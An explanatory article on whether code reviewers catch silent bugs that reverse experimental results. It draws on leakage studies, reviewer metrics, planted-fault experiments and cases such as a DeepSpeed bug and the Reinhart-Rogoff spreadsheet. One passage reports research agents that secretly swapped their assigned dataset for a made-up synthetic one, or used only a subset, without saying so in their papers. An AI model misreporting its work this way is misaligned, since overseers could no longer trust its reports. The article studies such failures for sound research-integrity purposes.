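# Can reviewers catch small bugs that reverse the result of an experiment?

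## What counts as a result-changing bug, and how reviewing is measured

In code review, a person or AI system other than the code's author checks the code for faults. In research, this guards against faults that turn a positive finding into a negative one, or vice versa, while the code still runs normally. AI systems also increasingly write the code being reviewed.

Scaling data, a routine step in machine learning, can introduce a bug that changes the result. Researchers fit a model to one part of a dataset, the training data, and then measure its accuracy on a separate part, the test data, which stands in for cases the model will meet later. Before fitting, the code often puts every column of numbers on a common scale by subtracting the column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both figures should come from the training data alone. If the programmer computes them on the full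 dataset before splitting it, information about the test data reaches the model and the test is no longer fair, but the code still runs without an error. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give a constructed example with 240 rows, in which accuracy is 88.3% when the code scales the data before the split and 82.5% when it learns the scale from the training data alone. They made the dataset small and built a strong shift into it, so the gap illustrates the fault but doesn't indicate its usual size.

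This kind of mistake is barely visible in the code. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes an AI tool that looks for such mistakes, and it shows a faulty scaling function next to a correct one. The faulty function has one extra line, which stacks the training and test data, and it calculates the mean and standard deviation from the stacked data. Both functions return scaled data in the same format.

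### Silent bugs and result-changing bugs

The scaling mistake is a silent bug, a fault that causes no crash or warning and gives plausible output. The term comes from software engineering, where *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) distinguishes these bugs by their lack of obvious symptoms. A crash leaves an error message and a timeout exposes a program that hangs, as *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) points out, but a wrong number looks much like a right one. The scaling mistake is also a case of data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches training or model selection and inflates scores.

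A result-changing bug is a fault in code or data handling that alters the conclusion researchers draw from an experiment. Many silent bugs don't, usually including scaling the data before splitting it into training and test sets. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) compared faulty and correct versions of the same analysis on up to 2,047 datasets, using AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Fitting the scaler on all the data changed the average score by no more than 0.005, while choosing the best of several models by their test scores raised it by 0.040. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) found a similar pattern on eight datasets. Scaling on all the data changed AUC by about 0.01 percentage points on average, while faults that exposed test labels or reused test rows raised it by 1.5 to 2.4 points.

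Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, showed that processing the whole dataset before splitting it can make a model look better or worse than it is, and that the distortion typically shrinks as the dataset grows. They also examined 20 papers in *Science* that tested predictive models on held-out data, and found that seven had processed the full dataset first. Those seven papers contain a silent bug, but this doesn't show that any of their conclusions is wrong.

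Whether a bug changes the result depends on the claim as well as the code. An error of half a point can reverse the result if one method leads another by 0.3 points, but not if it leads by ten. A reviewer therefore has to notice the bug and judge whether it could change the conclusion.

A normalization step changed the conclusion of a 2020 *Nature* paper, which reported that microbial DNA could be used to distinguish dozens of cancer types, with most models 95 to 100% accurate. In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023), Gihawi, Ge and colleagues selected samples and microbes for which every raw count was zero, so no method could distinguish one cancer from another. They then ran the original study's code on the normalized values for those entries. The classifiers still reached a median sensitivity of 0.94, meaning that the median classifier recognized 94%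 of tumours of its target type, because the normalization had given each cancer type distinctive values that the models learned. Gihawi and colleagues do not know exactly where the step went wrong, and they also found a second serious error, human DNA counted as bacterial. Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024) reports that the paper was retracted on June 26, 2024, by which time other papers had cited it 610 times.

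Some faults, called omission faults, consist of missing code rather than wrongly written code. Samsonau gives an example from a published speech-synthesis project. The program lets the user set a random seed, a starting number that should make a random split of the data come out the same way each time, but the code never passes that number to the random number generator. Every line present is fine, so to find the fault a reviewer has to know which line should be there.

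### What a reviewer looks at

Reviewers of an experiment may get the paper, the code and the logs. The paper is the authors' account of what they did. The code determines what the computer does. The logs record what happened in the actual runs, including settings, intermediate scores, error messages and abandoned attempts.

The difference matters most when the author is a research agent, an AI system that writes and runs experiment code and reports the results. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines two such systems, which typically propose a hypothesis, run experiments, write a paper and sometimes review it themselves. In one run, an agent replaced the dataset it had received with a synthetic one it made up. The reason recorded in its logs was faster prototyping, but the agent's paper did not mention the switch. In another run, the agent used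 only a subset of the data, which the researchers discovered by inspecting the code.

Luo and colleagues then tested an AI reviewer, a language model asked to find faults in code, logs or a paper. Given only the paper, it judged correctly whether a project had a methodological flaw 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. Accuracy figures for reviewers therefore mean little unless we know what material the reviewers had.

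Running code is also different from reading it, because it shows what the program does instead of leaving the reviewer to work that out, but it requires computing time and access to the data. The most basic form is computational reproduction, in which a reviewer runs the original code on the original data to see whether the published numbers come out. That catches a mistyped table or a missing file. It would not catch the scaling mistake, because the same faulty code on the same data gives 88.3% again. To expose that mistake by running the code, a reviewer has to change something, for instance by moving the split ahead of the scaling, or by running the program on data with no signal in it, as Gihawi and colleagues did.

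### Four numbers that describe a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 experiments, and 10 of them contain one result-changing bug each. The base rate, which is the share of reviewed items that contain a fault, is 10%. The reviewer catches half of the faulty experiments and wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Sound | 18 | 72 | 90 |
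| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of the faults present that the reviewer reports (5 of 10, or 50%). The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags as faulty (18 of 90, or 20%). Precision is the share of the reviewer's reports that are real faults (5 of 23, or 22%), so someone has to check all 23 reports to find the 5 real faults. Of the 77 experiments that the reviewer passed, 5 (6.5%) are faulty. Before the review, any given experiment had a 10% chance of being faulty, so a pass from this reviewer lowers that chance only modestly.

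Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the reviewer. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

If half of the experiments in the pile are faulty, the same reviewer's precision rises to 71% (25 true flags and 10 false ones) with no change in skill. However, 25 of the 65 experiments that pass, or 38%, are now faulty.

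This arithmetic helps explain some published figures. Samsonau's tool runs 66 separate checks on each file of code, one for each type of mistake. On test files written for the purpose, with at least three faulty and three sound examples of each type, 97.7% of its answers were correct. On 45 files from published papers that had played no part in its development, it raised 74 flags, of which a second AI model confirmed 40, a precision of 54%. Samsonau attributes the gap to the difference between tidy test files and real code. That is surely part of the reason, but the rarity of mistakes would produce much of the gap by itself. The tool ran close to 3,000 checks on the published code, so even if the 34 unconfirmed flags were all false alarms, the false-alarm rate would be little more than 1%. Because most types of mistake are absent from most files, even that low rate yields about as many false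 flags as true ones.

### Planted faults

For those published papers, Samsonau reports precision but no detection rate, because reviewers may all have missed some faults, so the total is unknown. To measure detection rates, researchers use planted faults, which they insert themselves, and record which reviewers find them.

*First Come First Served* (2022) uses a typical design. Participants review a code change spanning five files without being told that two of the files contain a defect. The two defects are randomly assigned to the first and last files, so any difference in detection can be attributed to position. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), 146 participants reviewed a change with a planted security flaw, believing that the study was about code review in general. One researcher read every remark to decide whether it identified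 the flaw, and a second read most of them. This care was necessary because the change also contained an ordinary bug, which several participants later said they had mistaken for the security flaw.

In such experiments the total number of faults is known, so the share that reviewers catch can be calculated. Every group also faces the same faults, which makes the experiments good for comparing one instruction with another, people with AI, or reviewing the paper with reviewing the code. For several reasons, they are a less reliable guide to how many faults reviewers catch in ordinary work.

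The experimenter picks the faults, and that choice affects how many reviewers find them. In the 2021 study, 52 of 80 participants (65%) found a textbook flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. Only 14 of the 66 who got the other version (21%) noticed that the program accepted a negative number where it should not. Both flaws had the same root cause, a missing check on user input. The researchers had also used pilot runs to see what share of people found the flaws. This was a sensible precaution against a test that everyone passes or everyone fails, but it makes the final percentages partly a product of the design. Both flaws also concern security in business software, and a reviewer who spots them may not spot a scaler in the wrong place.

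The base rate of bugs was also artificial, because every participant in both of these experiments received faulty code. The researchers therefore could not measure how often reviewers reject correct code, and a reviewer who objected to everything would have done very well.

Detection rates also depend on whether reviewers are told to look for bugs. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) planted two security flaws in a code change. Of the 33 developers who got no special instruction, one (3%) found the first flaw and seven (21%) found the second. Of the 41 who were asked to look for security problems, 46% found the first and 61% found the second. In the earlier experiment, 80 people missed the flaw at first, and 20 of them found it after hearing that the code contained one. A study that tells its reviewers to hunt for bugs may therefore overstate the detection rate of routine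 review by a wide margin. A study can also understate it by using online volunteers, who have no stake in the code and have never seen the project, whereas a colleague knows what the numbers should look like.

Even the total number of known bugs is only a minimum for the number present. In another test of Samsonau's tool, an AI model wrote 50 short programs containing 148 planted bugs. The tool caught 85% of these and also found 27 real bugs that were unintended. A scorer who counted only the planted bugs as real would have marked those 27 as false alarms.

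### Why the question matters now

AI systems now write much of the code in research, and few people check it in a way that would reveal a silent bug. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed accounts collected from 527 researchers in the summer of 2025, each describing one task done with an AI tool. When asked how they had decided that the output was acceptable, 52.8% described running the code, but only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. These are recollections of single episodes, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. But a program with a silent bug still runs to the end, so seeing it finish does not reveal the bug. The researchers' confidence in their checking was not reliably related to which checks they described. It was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and themselves.

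Research agents widen the gap between how much is written and how much people can read. For a single test, Luo and colleagues started one agent 1,000 times on the same task, stopping each run once it had prepared its data. At one hour per run, a person would need about half a year of full-time work to read them all. Luo and colleagues also note that several papers by AI systems, with varying amounts of human help, have passed peer review at workshops and at one major conference.

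## How a small change in code reverses a result

Most machine-learning experiments compare methods by their scores, so a bug that changes the scores can change the conclusion. The code prepares the data, trains the model, tests it, and computes the scores reported in the paper, and an honest mistake can occur at any of these stages.

### One mistake at each stage

Data preparation includes small details like the order of multiple-choice answers, which can inflate a model's score. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested language models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The program that loaded the questions listed the correct answers first, which favours any model that tends to choose the first option. In one early run, a model scored a perfect 1.000. The researchers then switched to a version of the test with one correct answer per question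 and shuffled the options.

Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found a bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used library for training language models. Training software works through the examples in batches and adjusts the model after each one. When a batch is too large for memory, the software splits it into pieces, calculates an adjustment for each piece, and adds these up before applying them. In one memory-saving mode, DeepSpeed used only the adjustment from the first piece. The cause was a single function call inside a branch of the code that ran only for the first piece, and moving the call out of that branch fixed the bug. Models trained with the faulty code averaged 48.3 on six tests, and this fix raised the average to 53.4. Also fixing a second bug, in how another library averaged errors over texts of different lengths,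 raised it to 54.0.

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring program. One of these programs cuts off a model's answer at the first line break. The model Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the cutoff came during the reasoning and left no answer to score. When they let the model finish, its score rose by 85.9 percentage points.

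Berriche and colleagues also found a mistake in another benchmark's analysis code, which divides the number of correct answers by the number of answers it can read instead of the number of questions. The model Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions. Both were correct, so the benchmark reports a score of 100%, but dividing by the number of questions gives 0.2%. Neither figure is a good measure of the model's ability. It scored 70.9% after the researchers standardized how the code asks the questions and reads the answers.

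People tend to notice an error this large, at least when it pushes a capable model's score close to zero. Errors of one or two points are easier to miss, and they matter most in close comparisons.

### When the difference changes sign

Let *D* be the true difference between the scores of methods A and B. If a bug shifts A's score by *a* and B's score by *b*, the measured difference is

$$(A + a) - (B + b) = D + (a - b)$$

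The sign reverses when *a* − *b* has the opposite sign from *D* and a larger absolute value. Only the difference between the two shifts matters. If a bug lowers both methods' scores by three points, the comparison between them is still right even though both published scores are wrong.

Suppose that A truly scores 71.0 and B 70.0, each averaged over five runs with different random seeds, and that each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 across runs. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the two averages would vary by chance, is √(0.5²/5 + 0.5²/5), or 0.32. Dividing the difference of 1.0 by this gives a *t* value of 3.2. With five runs per method, researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if *t* is above about 2.3 or below about −2.3, so they would correctly report that A is better. A bug that lowers A's scores by 1.5 points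 changes the difference to −0.5 and *t* to −1.6.

| Points the bug costs A | Measured difference | *t* | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.0 | 3.2 | A is better |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | 1.6 | No clear difference |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.6 | No clear difference |
| 2.0 | −1.0 | −3.2 | B is better |

Changing a result's significance therefore takes a much smaller bug than changing its sign. In this example, A's lead stops being significant once the bug lowers A's score by about 0.3 points. The sign changes at 1.0 point, and B looks significantly better from about 1.7 points. The smallest of these bugs may do the most damage, because a researcher who sees no clear difference will often drop the idea and never look at the code again.

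Running the experiment more times does not help. With 20 runs per method instead of five, the same bug still gives a difference of −0.5, but *t* becomes −3.2, so the researchers would now confidently report that B is better.

When an experiment compares more than two methods, a bug can also change their ranking. Berriche and colleagues standardized the scoring on all eight benchmarks without changing the questions or correct answers, and nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. On a test of 100 computer-security questions, the correlation between the old and new rankings was −0.47, so models that had ranked high tended to end up low. All four models built for cybersecurity fell three to seven places on that test. Some of the scoring changes fixed plain bugs, but others were choices on which experts could differ, so these shifts don't measure the effect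 of bugs alone.

A bug in code that every method shares can still lower one method's score far more than another's. The rule about line breaks applied to all ten models, but only Qwen3.6 lost its score because of it.

### Bugs that hit one side of a comparison

The DeepSpeed bug mattered because it weakened one side of a series of comparisons. The standard way to train a language model to reason is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning, in which it practises on problems and gets a reward for correct answers. Several recent papers proposed mixing the two and reported better results than the standard approach. The mixed methods were trained with software that does not use DeepSpeed, but some of the baselines, meaning the scores of existing methods that a new method has to beat, came from software that does. In the notation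 above, the larger bug left *a* at zero, while the two bugs together lowered *b* by as much as 5.7 points.

With the bugs fixed, the standard two-step approach averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, against 53.2 for the best of five mixed methods. On three tests outside mathematics, that mixed method still leads by 62.5 to 59.9. Limozin and colleagues retrained only two of the five mixed methods, once each, and took the other scores from the published papers. They could not confirm the exact set-up of every baseline. The reversal on mathematics is still credible because their repaired code and a separately written training program produced nearly the same score, 54.0 and 53.8.

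A result can be reversed even when the project's own code has no faulty line. *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (Morovati, Nikanjam et al., 2023) distinguishes bugs in the program that builds a model from bugs in the framework underneath it. A reviewer who reads only the project's own code cannot see a bug in the framework.

All the numbers needed for the formula are available in a case from speech recognition. Speech models process recordings in batches, and the software fills out the shorter recordings with padding, blank values that should not affect the output. In *When Good and Reproducible Results are a Giant with Feet of Clay*, Papi, Gaido and colleagues (2023) examined six widely used implementations of the Conformer, a leading design for speech models. They varied the batch size during testing, which should change only the amount of padding. The results of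 all six changed with the batch size, and the researchers traced this to three bugs in the handling of padding.

They then wrote a correct version, which got 10.52% of words wrong at every batch size. When they put all three bugs back, the error rate was 11.32% with one recording per batch, 14.25% with ten and 54.56% with 100. The first two figures would not have worried anyone, because earlier systems of a different design had error rates of 15.6% and 26.6% on the same data. Rerunning the faulty code at the same batch size would also have given the same number.

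Next they tested a technique that compresses the recording inside the model, which also reduces the padding. These are the error rates with one recording per batch, where lower is better:

| | Without compression | With compression | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 10.52 | 10.64 | +0.12, not significant |
| Code with the bugs | 11.32 | 10.39 | −0.93, significant |

The bugs shifted the compressed model by −0.25 and the plain model by +0.80, a gap of −1.05 that turns a true difference of +0.12 into −0.93. A researcher using the faulty code would therefore report that compression significantly improves accuracy, when the correct code shows no clear difference. The bugs also inflated the benefit of compression in translation from speech into eight languages. Compression improved the average score by 0.29 points with the correct code, and by 0.5 to 4.1 points with the bugs, depending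 on the batch size. Papi and colleagues chose compression because they expected it to hide the effects of the bugs, so their experiment shows how a reversal can happen, but not that any published comparison went wrong in this way.

Baselines can also be too low because of the way researchers test them. In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. In most of them, the reported score for the model before training was well below its score in official releases or standardized evaluations. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model does when tested properly. Likely causes include code that fails to recognize a correct answer in an unexpected format, a tight limit on the length of answers, and a poor setting for the randomness of the output. One of the papers reported a score of about 49% for a starting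 model on 500 mathematics problems, and a gain of 21.4 points from training with random rewards. The same starting model scores about 64% in standardized evaluations, which would leave a gain of about six points.

That last figure assumes that the faulty testing did not also lower the trained model's score. If it lowered that score by 15 points too, the errors cancel and the gain of 21.4 points stands. Chandak and colleagues could not rule this out, because they compared published scores and did not retest the trained models. There is some reason to doubt that the two drops were equal, because training may teach a model to give its answers in the expected format, and such a model loses fewer points when the testing program reads answers badly. The review casts doubt on the claimed gains but does not show how large the true gains are.

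A bug can also create the effect that a study reports. A paper at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference, argued that training language models on human feedback can teach them to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the paper's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and let a model easily earn rewards without doing the task properly. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim.

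### The Reinhart-Rogoff spreadsheet

The best-known spreadsheet error in economics, a bad formula, was only part of what was wrong with a 2010 study by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. The study covered 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009 and grouped each country's years by public debt as a share of national income (GDP). Average growth was 4.1% a year when debt was at most 30% of GDP and 2.8% in the two middle groups, but −0.1% when debt was above 90%. People used the study to argue for cutting public spending, and a budget plan that the US House of Representatives passed cited it and no other evidence on how high debt affects growth.

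Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, could not at first reproduce these figures from the data on Reinhart and Rogoff's website, because it did not specify which years and methods the study had used. Reinhart and Rogoff then sent them the working spreadsheet. Using it, Herndon, Ash and Pollin calculated average growth of 2.2% for the group with the highest debt, instead of −0.1%, and found no dramatic fall in growth at the 90% mark.

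They traced the difference to three causes. One was a coding error in a spreadsheet formula, which averaged only some of the cells it should have covered. New Statesman's *Reinhart and Rogoff* called this the most painful of the three problems and the least important.

The second cause was missing data. The calculation left out the first years after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, when all three had debts above 90% of GDP. New Zealand's growth rates in its four missing years were 7.7%, 11.9%, −9.9% and 10.8%, an average of 5.1%. Yet the calculation kept the same period for the United States, whose economy shrank in three of its four years of high debt. Reinhart and Rogoff neither mentioned nor explained these exclusions.

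The third was the weighting. Reinhart and Rogoff averaged each country's growth and then counted every country equally, however many years it had spent in the group. Suppose one country had a single year of high debt, with growth of −8%, and another had 19 such years, with growth of 2%. Average growth is −3% if each country counts equally and 1.5% if each year does. There are arguments for both methods. The years of one country are not independent of each other, which is a reason not to count every year equally, but counting countries equally can let a single bad year dominate the average.

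Herndon and colleagues found that the three problems made each other worse, so there is no simple way to divide the 2.3 points among them. Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledged some mistakes and stood by other parts of their analysis. The formula error is clearly a bug, the weighting is a choice that other economists reject, and the exclusions are somewhere between the two.

### Faults in the code that checks a benchmark

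Researchers also write code to check whether a benchmark measures what it should, and that code can have silent bugs too. In one common check, called a benchmark-validity audit, they edit the test questions and measure how the scores change. Changing only the wording or layout should not affect a model's score, but changing the meaning usually should. Li and colleagues ran such an audit on five safety benchmarks with two language models. For each pair of a benchmark and a model, they divided the effect of changing the meaning by the effect of changing the wording or the effect of changing the layout, whichever was larger. A ratio above 1 counts in the benchmark's favour. They also recorded every fault they found in their own code.

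In one case, a function was supposed to change the labels of the answer options, but it wrote the new labels to a field that the scoring program did not read. As a result, the model received every question unedited on two of the benchmarks. Unchanged scores would then look like evidence of a stable benchmark to anyone who assumed the labels had changed.

The team introduced another fault while repairing the first. The new scoring code compared how likely the model was to answer with each of two words, but it looked for them only among the model's 50 most likely words. Usually neither word was there, so the code recorded the same default answer every time. Changes of wording therefore had a measured effect of exactly zero. Changes of meaning had a measured effect of 0.2, because they changed the correct answer while the recorded answer stayed the same. The formula replaces a zero in the denominator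 with 0.01, so the ratio came to 20. That would have been strong support for the benchmark, even though the score did not depend on the model's answers. The team noticed the fault only because they looked at the probabilities behind the scores.

In a third case, the scoring was reversed. CrowS-Pairs is a benchmark that tests which of two sentences a model chooses, where one of them expresses a stereotype. An early version of the code counted the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so a score of 0.99 looked like near-perfect fairness but meant that the model almost always chose the stereotype. The bug affects every model in the same way, but it does not cancel out when models are compared. If each score *s* should have been 1 − *s*, the correct difference between two models with scores *A* and *B* is (1 − *A*) − (1 − *B*), which equals *B* − *A* instead of *A* − *B*. Every comparison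 is therefore reversed, however large the true difference.

All of this evidence comes from one team's record of one project, so it doesn't show how many other audits have such faults. It is still a reason not to assume that a check is more reliable than the thing it checks.

### How common errors are

Counts of known bugs are a poor guide to how many silent ones exist, because people are more likely to notice a crash. In *An Empirical Study on the Bugs Found while Reusing Pre-trained Natural Language Processing Models* (2022), 68.3% of the bugs crashed the program, 16.0% gave wrong output and 8.1% caused poor performance.

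Auditors can check, without seeing the code, whether the numbers in a paper are consistent with each other. For a classifier that flags faulty items, any three of precision, detection rate, false-alarm rate and base rate (the share of items that are faulty) determine the fourth. If a paper reports a detection rate of 50%, a false-alarm rate of 20% and a precision of 71%, about half of the items must be faulty. If the paper also states that 10% of the items are faulty, at least one of these four numbers is wrong.

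*The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (Shepperd, Guo and colleagues, 2019) applied checks of this kind to 49 papers on software defect prediction, which uses models to predict which parts of a program are likely to contain bugs. The papers reported 2,456 results, and 29% of these came with too little information to check. Of the remaining 1,741 results, 262 (15%) were inconsistent, spread over 16 papers. Seven papers, including one of those 16, made the statistical error of running many significance tests without making the threshold stricter. At the usual 5% threshold, 100 tests of differences that do not exist will produce about five significant results by chance. Altogether, 22 of the 49 papers (45%) had at least one demonstrable error.

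The audit doesn't show how many papers have a wrong conclusion, because an inconsistent number may come from a bug that reversed the result or from a typing error in one cell of a table. Shepperd and colleagues left open whether the errors affected any conclusions, but they cited a large study of psychology papers in which half of the papers contained an inconsistent statistical result and only 12% contained one that might have affected the statistical conclusion. If machine learning were similar, most papers with an error would still have the right conclusion, but nobody has shown that it is. The audit could also miss papers with serious bugs, because wrong numbers can be consistent. If researchers scale their data before splitting it, for example, the scores may be wrong but still agree with each other, so these checks would find nothing.

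*An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping team, checked a random sample of 101 newer papers in the same field, published from 2019 to 2023, for nine kinds of issue. It found 427 issues, with a median of four per paper, and only one paper had none. The number of issues did not fall over the five years.

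Nearly half of the 427 issues (208) concern reporting. The code was not linked in 82 papers and 50 papers were behind a paywall, but neither makes a result wrong. Destefanis and colleagues describe the issues as "not all fatal". Some of the remaining issues could well change a conclusion. In 24 papers the researchers apparently did not test their models on separate data, and in seven more it was unclear whether they had. Another 18 papers ran multiple significance tests without a correction, and 43 gave no way to tell whether the models did better than guessing. These are mostly weaknesses in experimental design that can be seen from the papers, and the audit did not look for bugs in the code.

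The two audits suggest that errors and weak practices are common in one area of machine learning, but neither measures how many papers have a bug that changes the result. Measuring that would require correcting each fault, rerunning the experiment and checking whether the conclusion still holds, as Limozin and colleagues did for a single group of papers.

### Where a bug ends and a design choice begins

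The clearest sign of a bug is that the code does something its authors didn't intend, such as dropping most of a training batch. A mismatch between the paper and the code is nearly as clear a sign. The paper on one of the cybersecurity benchmarks specifies sampling words with some randomness, but the published code always selects the most likely word. For one model, this changed the score by 40 points. Either setting might be reasonable, but readers of the paper will misunderstand what the researchers measured.

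Other choices can reverse a result even when nobody has made a mistake. A benchmark can score a multiple-choice question using the answer a model writes or the option to which the model gives the highest probability. On one security benchmark, Berriche and colleagues found that Qwen3.6 beats Gemma-4 by 85.9% to 45.7% with written answers, while Gemma-4 wins by 86.6% to 59.2% with probabilities. They consider neither method better in general. It would therefore be wrong to report either method as a bug, or to conclude from one of them alone that the winning model knows more about security.

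Whether a choice is defensible sometimes depends on the data. Leaving out unreadable answers does little harm if 10 of 1,000 answers are unreadable, but it makes no sense if 998 are.

Weak baselines are the hardest to classify. In the mathematics comparison, the best mixed method's own baseline was trained with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) ten times lower than other groups used, and some other settings also differed. None of this was a bug. When Limozin and colleagues retrained the baseline with the other groups' settings, its score rose from 48.3 to 53.8, almost as much as from fixing the two bugs, and the new method's lead shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1. The shift *b* has the same effect on the comparison whether it comes from a misplaced line or from too little work on the baseline. Unlike a misplaced line, though, a weak baseline has no definite correction,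 because there is always another setting to try.

A reviewer can tell a bug from a deliberate choice only by knowing what the authors intended, and often nobody wrote that down. Berriche and colleagues looked for nine settings, such as the wording of the instructions and the treatment of unreadable answers, in each of the eight cybersecurity benchmarks. The documentation alone was not enough to reproduce 44 of these 72 settings.

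## How many faults code reviewers find, and which ones they miss

Reviewing is easiest when someone has written down exactly what a program should do. Even then, careful reviewers tend to find only about half of the faults in the code. In the best-known measurement, *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985), 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students searched small programs for faults, both by reading the code and by testing it.

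### Reading and testing in the 1985 experiment

The professionals worked for NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation and had ten years of experience on average. The students were taking a software design course at the University of Maryland. The four programs were a text formatter, a plotting routine, a set of list-handling routines, and a program that maintains a database of references. They were 145 to 365 lines long and contained 34 faults in total. At least 19 of these were the original programmers' mistakes, so the results don't depend entirely on the researchers' idea of a typical fault.

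Everyone worked on three programs and used a different technique on each. In code reading by stepwise abstraction, the reader gets the code and a specification of what the program should do, but cannot run the program. The reader writes down what each of the smallest blocks of code does, combines these notes into descriptions of larger blocks until they cover the whole program, and then compares the result with the specification.

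For example, one of the list routines should return the first element of a list, or zero if the list is empty. A reader who works through its code will write down that it returns zero if the list has fewer than two elements, and the first element otherwise. This differs from the specification when the list has exactly one element, because the faulty code returns zero instead of that element.

The other two techniques were forms of testing. In functional testing, people get the specification and can run the program, but they don't see the code. They try every kind of input that the specification mentions, including values at the limits, and check the outputs. In structural testing, people see the code and choose inputs that make every statement run at least once. They get the specification only afterwards, to check the outputs.

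The professionals found an average of 5.09 faults per program by reading, 4.47 by functional testing and 3.25 by structural testing. Basili and Selby estimate that readers found 1.24 more faults per program than testers (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.75). Readers also found a larger share of each program's faults, by 16 percentage points. Since the professionals found 50% overall, this implies about 60% for reading and 44% for testing. Reading was also faster, at 3.3 faults per hour against 1.8 for either kind of testing.

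The students' results were less clear. In a group of 29, readers and functional testers did about equally well and structural testers did worse. In a group of 13, there was no significant difference between the techniques. These are the average detection rates for all 74 participants:

| Type of fault | Reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faults | 54% | 55% | 41% |
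| Something missing | 56% | 61% | 39% |
| Something written wrongly | 54% | 54% | 44% |
| Wrong assumption about another part of the program | 47% | 31% | 25% |
| Wrong path through the program | 43% | 67% | 49% |

Readers found omission faults about as often as other faults. An omission leaves no faulty line to notice, but readers had a specification and could look for sentences with no matching code. Structural testers chose their inputs from the code alone, and 44% of them found no omission faults.

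Individual results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. Some participants found every fault in a program and others found none. Experience explains little of this variation, since the correlation between years of professional work and the number of faults found was 0.22. The program mattered more. The professionals found about 75% of the faults in the list routines, 47% in the text formatter and 28% in the database program, which was the longest. Length is probably only part of the reason. Four of the seven faults in the list routines come from treating a list as one element shorter than it is, so anyone who noticed one of them had a good clue to the others.

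After each session, the professionals estimated what share of the faults they had found. On average they estimated 75%, but they had found 50%. Readers judged their own success fairly well, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.79 with their results. Functional testers' estimates were unrelated to their results. Basili recalled in *Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies* (1997) that readers thought they had found about half of the faults and were right, while functional testers thought they had found nearly all of them. More than 90% of the participants still believed that functional testing worked best.

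Basili and Selby also recorded the inputs that testers used, so they could tell whether a tester missed a fault because no input triggered it or because the tester overlooked the wrong output. The professionals' inputs made 62% of the faults visible in the output, but the professionals overlooked 30% of those, even though they had a specification to consult.

### Why later experiments put reading behind testing

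Later experiments with students gave the opposite ranking. Juristo, Vegas and colleagues ran a similar experiment eight times at four universities in Spain and Uruguay, with 455 students in all (*Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*). They used three programs of 146 to 209 lines with seven faults each, and made two versions of each program with different faults. The average detection rate was 79% for functional testing, 78% for structural testing, and 47% for code reading, which was included in six of the runs.

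Reading did only a little worse than in 1985, so most of the reversal comes from the much higher scores for testing. Those scores were higher partly because Juristo and colleagues credited testers with a fault if one of their inputs would expose it, whether or not they noticed the wrong output, while readers had to report the fault. Under the same rule, the professionals in 1985 would have scored 62% for testing, about level with their 60% for reading. If the students were instead credited only with faults they noticed, and they noticed 70% of those their inputs exposed, their score for functional testing would fall from 79% to 55%, and its lead over reading would shrink from 32 points to eight. This adjustment is rough, because the students may have noticed a different share.

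Differences in the people, the programs or the faults could explain the remaining gap. The students had far less experience than the professionals, and reading may depend more on experience. Olorisade, Vegas and Juristo pooled the results of the same eight experiments in *Determining the effectiveness of three software evaluation techniques through informal aggregation*, and found that the share of faults readers caught depended heavily on the program. Readers found 60% of the faults in a program that handles tree structures, 43% in one that stores a table of names, and 40% in one that interprets typed commands, which has the most complicated logic of the three. Functional testers found between 74% and 84% of the faults in each program.

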